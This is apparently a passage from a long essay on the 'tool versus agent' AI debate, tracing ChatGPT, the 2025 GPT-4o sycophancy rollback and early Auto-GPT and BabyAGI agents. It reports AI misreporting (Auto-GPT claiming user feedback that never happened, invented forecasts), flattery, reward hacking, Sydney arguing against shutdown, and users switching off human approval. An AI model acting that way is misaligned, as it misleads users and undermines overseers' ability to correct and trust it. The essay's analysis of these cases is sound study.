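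Branwen adds that "the pressure will always be there". These qualifications make the argument more plausible but harder to refute. If a field kept using tools for twenty years, the argument could still hold because something might be restraining the use of agents. The essay gives no dates and no measure of "considerably worse", so its claims can be tested only with facts about how well agents perform and what restrains their use.

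Carlsmith gives further reasons why an automated economy might rely on AI systems other than agents. Specialised systems may do many jobs without a broad understanding of the world, as specialised workers do in a factory. The dangers of agents are also a reason to build something else, and some developers may hesitate to build a system whose welfare could matter morally. He still concludes that many valuable tasks, from selling products to running scientific experiments, require strategic planning.

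That planning need not happen inside a single program. Carlsmith imagines automating the work of a company's chief executive with separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts each plan's effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for further systems. Together the systems pursue higher earnings, though none does so alone. People could do some of these jobs, including the oversight, but they would hold up the process more as the other parts became faster. Drexler, who expected specialised AI services to win economically, disputed that full automation would follow. The example matters for the 2016 forecast because a market full of separate tools could still contain agents.

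### Five kinds of action

Branwen's argument about intelligence depends on a broad meaning of "action", which includes choosing what to compute or what to learn from as well as buying a ticket or firing a missile. The essay arranges these actions in levels, from those inside a single calculation to those in the outside world.

- Within a calculation, a neural network can choose which parts of its input deserve attention. A translation program, for example, can look back at the important words of a sentence while it produces each new word.
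- During training, a program can choose how far to adjust the network after each batch of examples. Large adjustments learn quickly but can overshoot, so a program that varies their size can do better than one with a fixed setting.
- When selecting data, a network that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat can ask for more cats. Otherwise it could learn to answer "dog" every time and still be right on 99 photos out of 100.
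- In designing a network, a program can choose the number and type of its layers by testing many versions, in place of a researcher who adjusts them by hand.
- In the outside world, a system can try something and learn from the result. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself and found positions that the collection did not contain, which took it from professional to superhuman strength.

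The mathematical case is clearest for data selection. Branwen cites a result that, on a toy problem, choosing which examples to label reduces the number needed for an error of *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*). For example, a learner might have to find a hidden boundary on a line from 0 to 1, where every point to the left is a "no" and every point to the right is a "yes". With labels for random points, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. A learner that chooses its points can get the label for the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. Ten labels are enough, because ten halvings narrow the interval to 1/1,024. Real problems seldom divide so neatly, but the reason for the saving is general. Most examples lie far from any boundary, so their labels add little information.

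The same idea explains why passive data can leave dangerous gaps. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a record of their behaviour contains few examples of how to recover from one. Branwen mentions "ladders" in Go, which are chases across the board that a good player abandons once the chase is lost. Programs trained only on human games could have serious trouble responding to ladders. A learner that practises gets into such positions and finds out what to do. The difference can become large over a long task, because a mistake may take an imitator into a situation absent from its training data, where it is likely to make another. In the worst case, the imitator's total loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

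Some skills hardly appear in passive data. Branwen imagines a collection of random movements by a robot arm meant to grip an object. A successful grip takes a long, precise sequence of movements, so the collection would probably contain none, and adding more random movements would help little. But a robot that can repeat and vary its most promising attempt makes progress.

### A tool can be the product

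Some of the five levels support the conclusion better than others. A translation program with an attention mechanism still only displays a translation. A developer can let software choose the training data, the size of each adjustment and the design of the network, then sell the finished network as a tool. Even AlphaGo, which learned by playing, could show a person the move it had chosen and stop. These cases are evidence that an AI benefits from making choices while it is learning or calculating, but they don't establish that the finished product needs permission to act for its user.

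Branwen answers that there is no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that the more of them a system can model and control, the more it can do. This is most convincing for questions that no existing data can settle. If a chemist asks which of two compounds is less toxic and nobody has measured either, a system that can run the experiment will beat one that can only guess. But the chemist can also run the experiment, as in Karnofsky's proposal, and nothing in the essay rules this out. It is just slower, so this part of the argument about intelligence depends on the economic argument about delay.

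Carlsmith supports a moderate version of Branwen's claim. He argues that even an AI that only predicts events or supplies information might benefit from planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Like Bostrom, he warns that such planning could also arise by accident. But he thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Many would have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether language models like GPT-3 planned at all when they wrote it.

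### The proof that an agent can always imitate a tool

Besides the examples, Branwen offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can decline to take any action except communicating, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Where actions don't help, it can therefore match the tool, and where they do help, it can do better. If *T* is the set of behaviours open to a tool, *A* is the set open to an agent, and *V*(*b*) is the value of behaviour *b*, then *T* is contained in *A*, and so

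max *V*(*b*) over *A* ≥ max *V*(*b*) over *T*

The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. The same reasoning proves that a chess player who is allowed to cheat does at least as well as one who isn't. The proof doesn't establish how much the extra options help, and they might not help at all. Branwen accepts that a reader could agree with the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

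The proof applies to real systems only if a developer can find the best behaviour in the agent's larger set. Branwen states this condition, requiring enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Either requirement can go unmet. With 10,000 trial runs, for example, a developer can test each of a tool's 100 possible behaviours 100 times, but each of an agent's 10,000 possible behaviours only once. The agent's highest-scoring behaviour may then have come first by chance. The agent could imitate the tool, but the developer cannot reliably tell from these trials that doing so would be better.

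The proof also doesn't account for the time and computation that training takes. Boaz Barak raised this problem in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no purposes of its own. Barak proposed that language models supply intelligence in the same way to whoever uses them, whether a human or an agent built on top of the model. He attributed 99.9% of the computation used to build a model such as GPT-3.5 to predicting text, and said that a little further training made it a useful chatbot. A developer who wants trillions of training steps can't have the model act and wait for a reward at each one, and Barak thought it would be hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than prediction on fixed data.

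Barak agreed that agents would be useful, that people would build them and that humans would not always stay in the loop. He disagreed about where their intelligence comes from, and here the history of GPT-3 favours him. The expectation in 2016 was that a passive learner could not build up its abilities by itself, yet GPT-3 acquired a wide range of them by predicting a fixed collection of text. Branwen later took GPT-3's skill at imitating agents as evidence that a tool might come to plan like an agent, and noted that imitation can itself count as a form of reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour. That may be so, but the people who wrote the text had taken the actions, and the model only had to predict their words. Barak's percentage doesn't settle the question either, because it measures computation rather than ability. A short period of practice could make a large difference to a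 model that already knows a great deal, and developers have since been able to test this with models trained to act.

Last, the proof assumes that success is measured by *V*, the real value of the result, but training uses a score *M* that someone has to define. Suppose a travel agent program earns a high score for buying a ticket at a low price. It might buy the $80 ticket even if the passenger can't make one of the connections. It would then score better than a tool that displays the list, but leave the passenger stranded. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A larger set of actions can only raise the highest available *M*, but it may lower *V* because it contains more ways to score well without doing the job. A tool can mislead its user for the same reason, but the user has a chance to notice the short connection before paying.

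### Predictions to test

Branwen's essay doesn't set these forecasts out as a list. They follow from its premises and can be checked against products released since 2022.

1. Once an agent does a job reliably, most people who used a tool for that job switch to the agent. Branwen would be wrong if they went on choosing advice when a good agent cost about the same.
2. Agents that are much worse than tools fail to spread, and adoption rises as their error rates fall. A clumsy early agent that people abandon is consistent with the argument, while a dependable one that hardly anyone adopts is evidence against it.
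3. As models become faster and take on longer jobs, companies remove approval steps or let one approval cover more work. Karnofsky's plan also ends with less review, but only after trials in each field have gone well, so the order of events distinguishes the two forecasts.
4. People who remain in the loop approve almost everything and catch few serious errors. Records of how users answer permission prompts can test the first part, but the second requires knowing which actions they should have refused.
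5. When one company succeeds with an agent, rivals that sold tools release agents of their own, including rivals that had thought the risk too high.
6. Tools last longest under strict laws, in work where rare mistakes are disastrous, and where one fault could affect many systems at once. If they last just as long in unregulated, low-risk work, something other than Branwen's brakes is preserving them.
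7. Models that practise by acting outperform models trained only on fixed data, even when the user wants nothing except an answer. If better prediction of text continues to account for most of the improvement, Barak's account is closer to the truth.
8. A finished model gives better answers when it can choose its own searches, run programs and decide how long to work on a question. The comparison has to use the same model with and without these freedoms, since a newer model might do better for other reasons.

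## ChatGPT as a test of the tool proposal

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took in text and returned more text. ChatGPT did the same in November 2022, and GPT-4 still returned only text in March 2023. The first ChatGPT did nothing between messages. It could not look up fares or buy a ticket, so someone who asked it for the cheapest sensible flight got general advice on finding one. It could draft a complaint to the airline, but the user had to send it.

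These were also the first widely used programs that could help with almost any subject, which made them a fair test of Karnofsky's proposal. They supported his claim that a general AI could be a tool. One program wrote poems, explained tax rules and corrected code, and left every action to a person. It also worked from a fixed body of data, as his sketch required, because it could draw only on its training and the conversation.

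His claim that tools would be the default also held for these years, but not for the reason he gave. He had expected developers to withhold the power to act until they trusted a system, but OpenAI had no execution step to leave out, because training had never created one.

### Answers without a visible calculation

Internally, ChatGPT worked little like the tool Karnofsky had described. Suppose a user asks which of three jobs to take. Karnofsky's tool would score each job on stated criteria and show the scores beside the winner. The scores ChatGPT calculates are probabilities for the next piece of text. If the user asks for ratings out of ten, the model writes "8" because "8" is a likely continuation, and the number may have no connection with what led it to recommend the job. It produces the explanation of its choice in the same way, so the user can't be sure that the ratings and explanation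 summarize a calculation that took place.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints a passage in which Karnofsky conceded that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode, such as copying a human mind as a "black box" and then augmenting it. A language model trained on human writing is closer to that black box than to Google Maps, yet it ran as a tool without difficulty. OpenAI only had to leave the output unconnected to anything else, and did not have to find where in the network scoring ends and execution begins. Because that boundary was missing, however, users could not see the model's reasoning.

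### How people scored the debate in 2023

On 8 April 2023, less than a month after GPT-4 came out, Ben West asked readers of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, who had been right (*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, 2023). West had seen people on Twitter dismiss Yudkowsky for bad predictions, and also wanted to know whether safety plans that rely on tool-like AI were promising.

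JP Addison answered the next day that both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems were useful for far more than supporters of tool AI would have predicted, but they were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who would have expected so much general ability to require agency. Addison was tempted to call the debate a draw, but then reread Karnofsky, found a narrower argument that AI need not be an agent, and thought it fitted the world of 2023.

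Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to "extremely", writing that the models predict humans, and humans are fairly agentic. Many users had also found that Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, tried to persuade them not to shut it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock, but far less so than one would expect of an AI that could pass the American law school entrance test. The testing group ARC Evals had needed to coax GPT-4 into showing even rudimentary agency.

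Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, was more concerned with where AI was heading. On 10 April he wrote that development was moving by default towards the kind of agent Yudkowsky's institute had worried about, and he gave the forecast five years to fail. West had asked the same question on LessWrong, where one reader of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen was winning in the end because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

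These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Addison described the products of April 2023, which fit Karnofsky's essay. Kokotajlo and the LessWrong reader described what developers were about to do with those products, which fits Branwen's. But Addison's surprise counts against Branwen's claim that systems that act will also be the more intelligent ones, because in early 2023 the most capable general AI available to the public only answered questions.

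Another participant in West's thread, RobertM, thought the distinction itself was confused. RobertM argued that a useful answer lets its reader steer the future towards a narrow target. If an AI plans better than people do, the danger therefore comes from the goals of its plans, and it hardly matters whether the AI can act. GPT-4 was not a test of this argument, because its plans were seldom better than a competent person's and users could still judge them.

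The LessWrong discussion also produced evidence on a different part of the debate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once used the film *Fantasia* to show how hard it is to give a machine a goal. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. If a program's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full, water on the floor doesn't lower the score. If the program also tries to maximize its expected score, it has a reason to keep adding water when the cauldron is 99% certain to be full, to reach 99.9%. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, since that would lower the expected score.

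A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that ChatGPT doesn't behave like this. If directing a general system towards a common-sense goal were as hard as the story suggests, GPT-4 should already have made many silly mistakes by taking instructions too literally, and mostly it didn't. Another commenter gave the likely reason that the base model had learned to imitate how people use language, and people who say "fill the cauldron" want only an ordinary full cauldron.

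Yudkowsky had listed understanding the user's wishes among the unexplained parts of Karnofsky's pseudocode, and this part turned out to be fairly easy. The commenter accepted that worries about deception and the pursuit of power remained. The comparison with Soares's broom is also imperfect, because the broom acted to maximise a score and ChatGPT wasn't acting at all.

### Agency latent in text prediction

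Habryka's remark that the models predict humans suggests that agency was already present in these tools. Much of the pretraining text comes from people who were trying to achieve something. For example, a seller who has bluffed about having another buyer will write the next email differently from one who hasn't. A model that keeps track of the bluff predicts that email better, so pretraining favours models that do. When a user later asks such a model to write as the seller, it can keep the bluff going. It can produce the next step of a plan in the same way, which a scaffold can then carry out.

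In November 2021, someone asked how Karnofsky's essay had aged. Branwen replied that GPT-3 and similar models had shown the line between tools and agents to be "very slippery and unprincipled". Branwen compared agency to security flaws in software, which appear by default and are hard to keep out of any interesting system. Developers therefore couldn't assume that a model lacked agency just because they hadn't tried to build it in.

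Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* discusses the pseudonymous writer Janus's September 2022 argument that GPT was a simulator, rather than one of the agents, genies or oracles that writers in the 2010s had compared. On this view, a language model can continue the words of a saint, a swindler or a weather report, depending on the text it receives. It need not share a character's goals, just as the laws of physics govern people without sharing theirs. Any goals belong to the character, and a new prompt can replace that character with another.

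On this account, Sydney's pleas might have been imitations of what threatened machines say in stories. A model with a lasting wish to keep running could produce the same words, so the transcripts aren't enough to tell whether the pleas were anything more. But Sydney couldn't continue the argument once the user closed the window.

A character's plan is also limited by what the model knows. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* observes that a language model doesn't know what day it is, where it is or who it might be working for. If it somehow invented a disastrous plan, it would almost certainly get some of the details wrong. This limits the danger when the model gets one attempt and no feedback. A scaffold weakens that protection because it can return the error message from a failed step and let the model try again.

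Commenters under *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post arguing that people will eventually build AI with full agency, disagreed about how much agency language models already had. One found a "very surprising lack of agency" and complained that alignment theorists had never predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. Another answered that the models had an enormous amount, since they wrote plans nobody had asked for and could control robots usefully without further training. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing its programming interface in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. The first commenter replied that a model will use whatever tools people give it but shows no discernible drive to change the world.

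The two used "agency" differently. The first meant a tendency to pursue something without being asked, and the second meant the ability to behave like an agent when given a suitable prompt or scaffold. ChatGPT had a good deal of the ability and showed little sign of the tendency. The ability is already a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because it means that the step from a tool to an agent can be short. The tendency matters more for predictions that an AI will resist its users.

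MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) suggests why the tendency was missing. It responds to people who asked when those who had expected agents would admit that language models didn't want much. MIRI connects this lack of wanting to how poor models of the time were at long tasks, such as large new engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. A system that finishes a long project has to keep returning to its aim when something gets in the way, and from outside this looks like wanting. ChatGPT is consistent with this idea but can't confirm it, because it showed little wanting and was also poor at long tasks. Models that can complete long tasks are a better test.

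The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the comparison with agents altogether. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, she calls language models "cultural technologies", like print, libraries and search engines, which give people access to what others have created. This describes most uses of ChatGPT in 2023 well. Unlike a library, however, a model can write a new plan to suit each user, and this ability makes it easy to convert into an agent.

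### Trained to please

Karnofsky reasoned that Google Maps gains nothing when a driver accepts its route, so a tool has no reason to trick anyone. Chat models are different because part of their training rewards answers that people like, and people can like an answer because it is right or because it tells them what they want to hear.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

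In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the reward is

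*R* = *w* × quality + (1 − *w*) × approval

and the model can give either of two answers to a user with a bad business plan.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward at *w* = 0.8 | Reward at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Given the same two answers, training makes the candid one more likely if quality has most of the weight, and the flattering one more likely if the weights are equal.

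OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their response. The company later called this decision "the wrong call". Approval from users had helped to cause the fault and then helped the model pass the review. This is a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, in which the person reading the answer is the main safeguard, because readers are poorly placed to catch an error that they enjoy.

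*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT that they embraced hunger and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating this state. ChatGPT supplied them. Because the disorder was feigned, the exchange is evidence of what the model would tell a sick person, but not that anyone was injured. The danger was clear from the request, and the reply could do harm without the program executing anything.

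The model could have done all this without a plan. Training had made flattering replies more likely, and the finished model produced them whether or not it gained anything from them in that conversation. A system that pursued longer conversations, for example, would flatter users who responded to flattery and be blunt with those who preferred bluntness, and it might hide the habit from testers who could remove it. OpenAI's account contains no sign of such behaviour. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

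Karnofsky was therefore right, at least on this evidence, to doubt that a tool would scheme against its user, but wrong to infer that it would have no tendency to mislead. He looked for a motive in the running program, whereas ChatGPT's tendency to mislead came from a score applied during training and persisted after the scoring stopped. The harm also differs from the misuse he worried about, because the user can be the victim and neither the user nor the developer needs to intend it.

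Plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 over delusions and self-harm allege that conversation alone can do serious damage. Proof that a chatbot's replies contributed to a death would refute the idea that an AI is safe as long as it can only talk. It would not show that the model was trying to cause the death, so a court could find the product dangerous to its users without finding anything like the deceptive oracle of the earlier debate.

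After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. Before the update, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. The company promised to let problems of honesty, reliability and personality block a release even when user tests looked good, to add tests for flattery, and to let some volunteers try new models early. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

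## Auto-GPT and the first language-model agents

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the middle of March 2023. By 2 April, two people outside the company had published programs that ran it in a loop to pursue a goal. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, described a similar program on Twitter on 28 March and then published a shorter version, BabyAGI. Neither of them trained a model, and their programs sent requests to OpenAI's existing models, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* explains. In *BabyAGI*, Nakajima counted 140 lines in the shorter version, 105 of them code. Tallinn had described a "master" program of this kind to Karnofsky in 2011.

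Both men began with the idea of automating a business. Richards's first demonstration was an AI that would develop and run companies to increase its user's net worth. Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*

Most of the techniques already existed. In 2021 Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 using a web browser to buy a pair of AirPods, and OpenAI's WebGPT could search the web and answer questions with references. In 2022 Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a prompt template in which a model writes out its reasoning, chooses an action from a list, reads the result and reasons again. For *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia Capital read Auto-GPT's code and found a modified ReAct loop, with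 a second request that asks the model to criticise its proposed action. The new programs added a plan that the model could keep revising.

### Two short runs

BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks. It uses three separate prompts to have a language model do the first task, propose new tasks based on the result, and put the list in order. The *BabyAGI User Guide* for LangChain, a software library for building on language models, shows a run with the goal of writing a weather report for San Francisco.

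The first task was to make a to-do list, and the model's answer became five tasks, with writing the report third. The scaffold then moved to the first task on the list, which was to gather the day's expected temperatures. The model's output stated that the temperatures had been gathered and gave a range of 55 to 68°F. The model had no connection to a forecast, so it had made the numbers up. The list then grew to nine tasks, which pushed the report to eighth. For the next task, checking current conditions, the model gave a different range, 60 to 70°F. The guide's code stopped the run after three rounds, before the model had written the report.

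The contradiction arose because the scaffold retrieved only the names of completed tasks when it prepared the next one, even though it had stored their results in a memory that it could search by meaning. The model therefore had a record that it had looked up the temperatures, but not the temperatures themselves. Nakajima's original version ran unattended towards a goal, but it only produced text and executed nothing. Other developers soon connected it to the internet.

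Auto-GPT could act from the start. In each round, GPT-4 returns its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, which the scaffold runs. LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* records a run of LangChain's own implementation, with a request for a table of the winners of the last five Boston Marathons up to 2022. GPT-4 chose nine commands:

1. Search the web for the winning times.
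2. Search again, although its written thoughts called for opening a web page.
3. Open Wikipedia's list of winners and extract the times.
4. Save a table of four winners to a file.
5. Save the same table under another name.
6. Save a third table, with a row noting that the 2020 race did not take place.
7. Display the table.
8. Display it again.
9. Finish.

The third table was correct for the men's race but left out the women's. Five commands would have been enough for the task, and the program ended with a message that the table was complete, without including the table. Still, this was real agency on a small scale, because when the first search didn't help, the program found another source without anyone telling it to.

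### Popular but not useful

Auto-GPT reached the top of the trending lists on GitHub and Twitter within about two weeks. Chen reported that it had overtaken the Python programming language in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The number of approved plugins, which add commands, rose from two to almost 20 in two weeks. The trade press also covered the excitement, as in ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023).

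Investors had already begun funding agents, or at least the prospect of them, before anyone had one that worked well. By April 2023, Adept and Inflection, two start-ups building commercial AI assistants, had raised $415 million and $225 million respectively, and Inflection was reportedly seeking up to $675 million more.

A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both programs for a couple of weeks and could not find "a single practical use case" in which they did a good job. The most successful session took 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for an imaginary company. The reviewer had specified that the company collects no personal data, but the privacy policy said it might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour. In another session, Auto-GPT proposed testing a Windows tutorial on a group of users. The reviewer approved the step, and about ten seconds later the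 program reported that it had improved the text "based on the feedback received", although no users had tested it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *On AutoGPT* (2023) that the program had accomplished "absolutely nothing". He then softened this slightly, noting that some people said it was good at market research, but he added that most favourable reports concerned things GPT-4 or Bing could already do with a few more prompts. Richards did not claim more for the program. In the documentation for *Auto-GPT*, his company, Significant Gravitas, warns that it may do badly in complex business settings and asks anyone who finds otherwise to share the results.

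This history contradicts Karnofsky's expectation that developers would not connect software to something that acts unless they were very confident it was safe. Richards released Auto-GPT as an experiment and let the public find its faults. By default, the program asked for approval before each command, and Richards told Vice that human supervision should remain essential, according to DirectIndustry (2023). But users could approve 100 commands at once, or start a "continuous mode" that never asked. The documentation called this mode potentially dangerous and advised against it, but explained how to turn it on. Auto-GPT's users could therefore remove human review on the first day they tried the program, whereas Karnofsky's plan called for successful trials first.

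### How errors add up

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI tended to fail in a few ways. They repeated steps, as in the marathon run. They also lost track of what they had done. When the Tom's Hardware reviewer asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials, it wrote the first, replaced the whole list and started again at number one. They also invented things and then relied on them. Chen found that an agent planning a child's birthday party tried to open a nonexistent file of the daughter's preferences. Other agents got stuck when they couldn't view a Twitter post, because they didn't work out that they needed to log in.

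A chatbot makes similar mistakes, but its user can correct each answer before asking the next question. An agent builds on the wrong answer. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and a job needs *n* steps to go right, the chance of finishing the job is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
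| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | about 693 |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will nearly always fail a 50-step task, even though the same accuracy is enough for a useful chatbot. Small gains in reliability matter so much because, as the last column shows, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent take on jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

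The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can repair them, and neither is quite true. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 95% of jobs and every step wrong on the other 5%, perhaps because those jobs involve a website it can't read. Its reliability per step is 95%, but it completes 95% of 50-step jobs rather than the 8% the formula predicts. Real errors fall between these extremes, so an agent's reliability per step doesn't determine how it will do on long jobs.

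Recovery can matter even more. If an agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps but notices and repairs a share *r* of those errors, then

*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent is 95% reliable at each of 50 steps, repairing half of its errors raises its success rate from 8% to 28%. Repairing four in five raises it to 61%, the same as an agent with 99% reliability that repairs nothing. This calculation assumes that repairs take no extra work and are always possible. An agent can rewrite a faulty file, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. It also has to notice the error. The early agents often didn't, because they stored made-up information as results and had no reason to check it in later steps.

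### Test scores in 2023

Two tests from 2023 measured how far these systems fell short. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing web content. It used 812 tasks and checked whether the agent had achieved the result, such as placing the right order. One task was to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on a map and add it to a project's description. The best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models could not explore or recover from failures, which fits the arithmetic above.

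*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. One is how many patients enrolled in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. People answered 92% correctly, taking about six minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly, using plugins that a person had picked for each question. The questions require no bookings, posts or uploads, so GAIA tests an agent's ability to find answers but not to change anything.

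Auto-GPT's own GAIA results appear in a comparison in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), which uses the 300 questions whose answers are not public.

| System | Easiest questions | Middle level | Hardest | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |

Auto-GPT therefore answered 15 questions correctly, while the same model without the loop answered 12. This is close to a direct test of Branwen's claim that freedom to act makes a system better at answering questions, and in 2023 the gain was tiny. GPT-4 improved far more when a person chose its tools than when it chose them itself.

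The scores in the third row also fall roughly in line with the compounding formula. The easiest questions take up to about five steps and the middle ones about five to ten. If the middle questions take twice as many steps as the easiest, the formula gives 30.3% squared, or 9.2%, close to the actual 9.7%. The match may be partly luck, because the harder questions also require more kinds of tools.

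These scores are now out of date. By October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed an agent using Claude Opus 4 at 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions, and Anthropic has since replaced that model several times. The public questions are a different set from the 300 in the table, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement. WebArena's scores are harder to update. *WebATLAS* (2025) reports that many of the original tasks are impossible to complete and, like several other projects, uses a checked subset of 165. Results on the subset are not comparable with the original 14.41%.

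*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an exception for agents that are much worse than tools, which accounts well for Auto-GPT's lack of adoption. Auto-GPT answered about a third as many GAIA questions as GPT-4 did when a person chose its plugins. It was also expensive, because every round of the loop cost money. The GitHub stars and the funding support the other half of the argument, that pressure to build agents would appear whether or not they worked. But Auto-GPT failed as a product, so testing whether people will switch once agents become reliable would require better agents.

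### Alignment writers respond

Within weeks, people who worried about dangerous AI were debating what the new programs meant. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (April 2023), Seth Herd wrote that he had expected something like them, but not that the first versions would take only about three days to build. He predicted that the loop would make models dramatically more capable and fill the internet with bots within a year. ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT that someone had told to destroy humanity, particularly alarmed him. Herd thought it too stupid to get far, but it showed that an agent doesn't have to develop a harmful goal itself, because a user may give it one as a joke.

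Herd also saw an advantage in these agents receiving their goals and planning in English, because people can read what they are trying to do. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were optimistic for a similar reason, that such an agent stores its goals in a form people can read. But readable plans make an agent safer only to the extent that they match what it does, and in the early runs they did not always match. In the marathon example, GPT-4 wrote that it would open a web page and then issued a search command. In the Windows session, it described feedback from users who didn't exist.

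Mowshowitz welcomed the weak agents for another reason. He thought AI would be safer if it remained a tool, but people had shown they would turn any model they could get into an agent. He therefore thought it better to do this with GPT-4 right away and learn from small accidents than to wait until someone did it with a far stronger model. He called the danger of waiting an "agent overhang". His argument assumes that early accidents resemble later ones. Loops and invented files are easy to spot, so they offer little practice in catching an agent competent enough to hide what it is doing.

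Sarah Constantin, whose essay Mowshowitz discussed, doubted that Auto-GPT was a step towards dangerous agents. She argued that such an agent would need to understand cause and effect and keep its goal as its picture of the world changed, and she didn't expect this in the 2020s. BabyAGI had the second problem when it lost track of its goal, a weather report, within three rounds. Constantin also thought the financial incentive to solve these problems was fairly weak. Mowshowitz was confident that she was wrong about the incentive, and the sums already invested in Adept and Inflection support him.

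In a later review of his post, Herd wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. Models had needed special training to reason well step by step, because people seldom write down all of their thinking. The code of web pages was often too messy for models to follow, and agents read pages better once they could view them as images. He had also overestimated how much effort would go into agents rather than better models, though the large companies were shifting toward agents by the time of the review.

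## Models trained to act: web research and computer use

Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in a loop, but nobody had trained GPT-4 to work that way, and the loop barely improved its answers. From late 2024, developers trained models to do web research and use computers. Researchers could then test Branwen's claim that a system free to choose its actions also reasons better, by comparing similar models with and without tools, and with and without training in using them.

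### Practice on problems with checkable answers

OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its training in detail. Both companies started with a pretrained model and rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

DeepSeek's method compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt earns a reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then receives the score

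score = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

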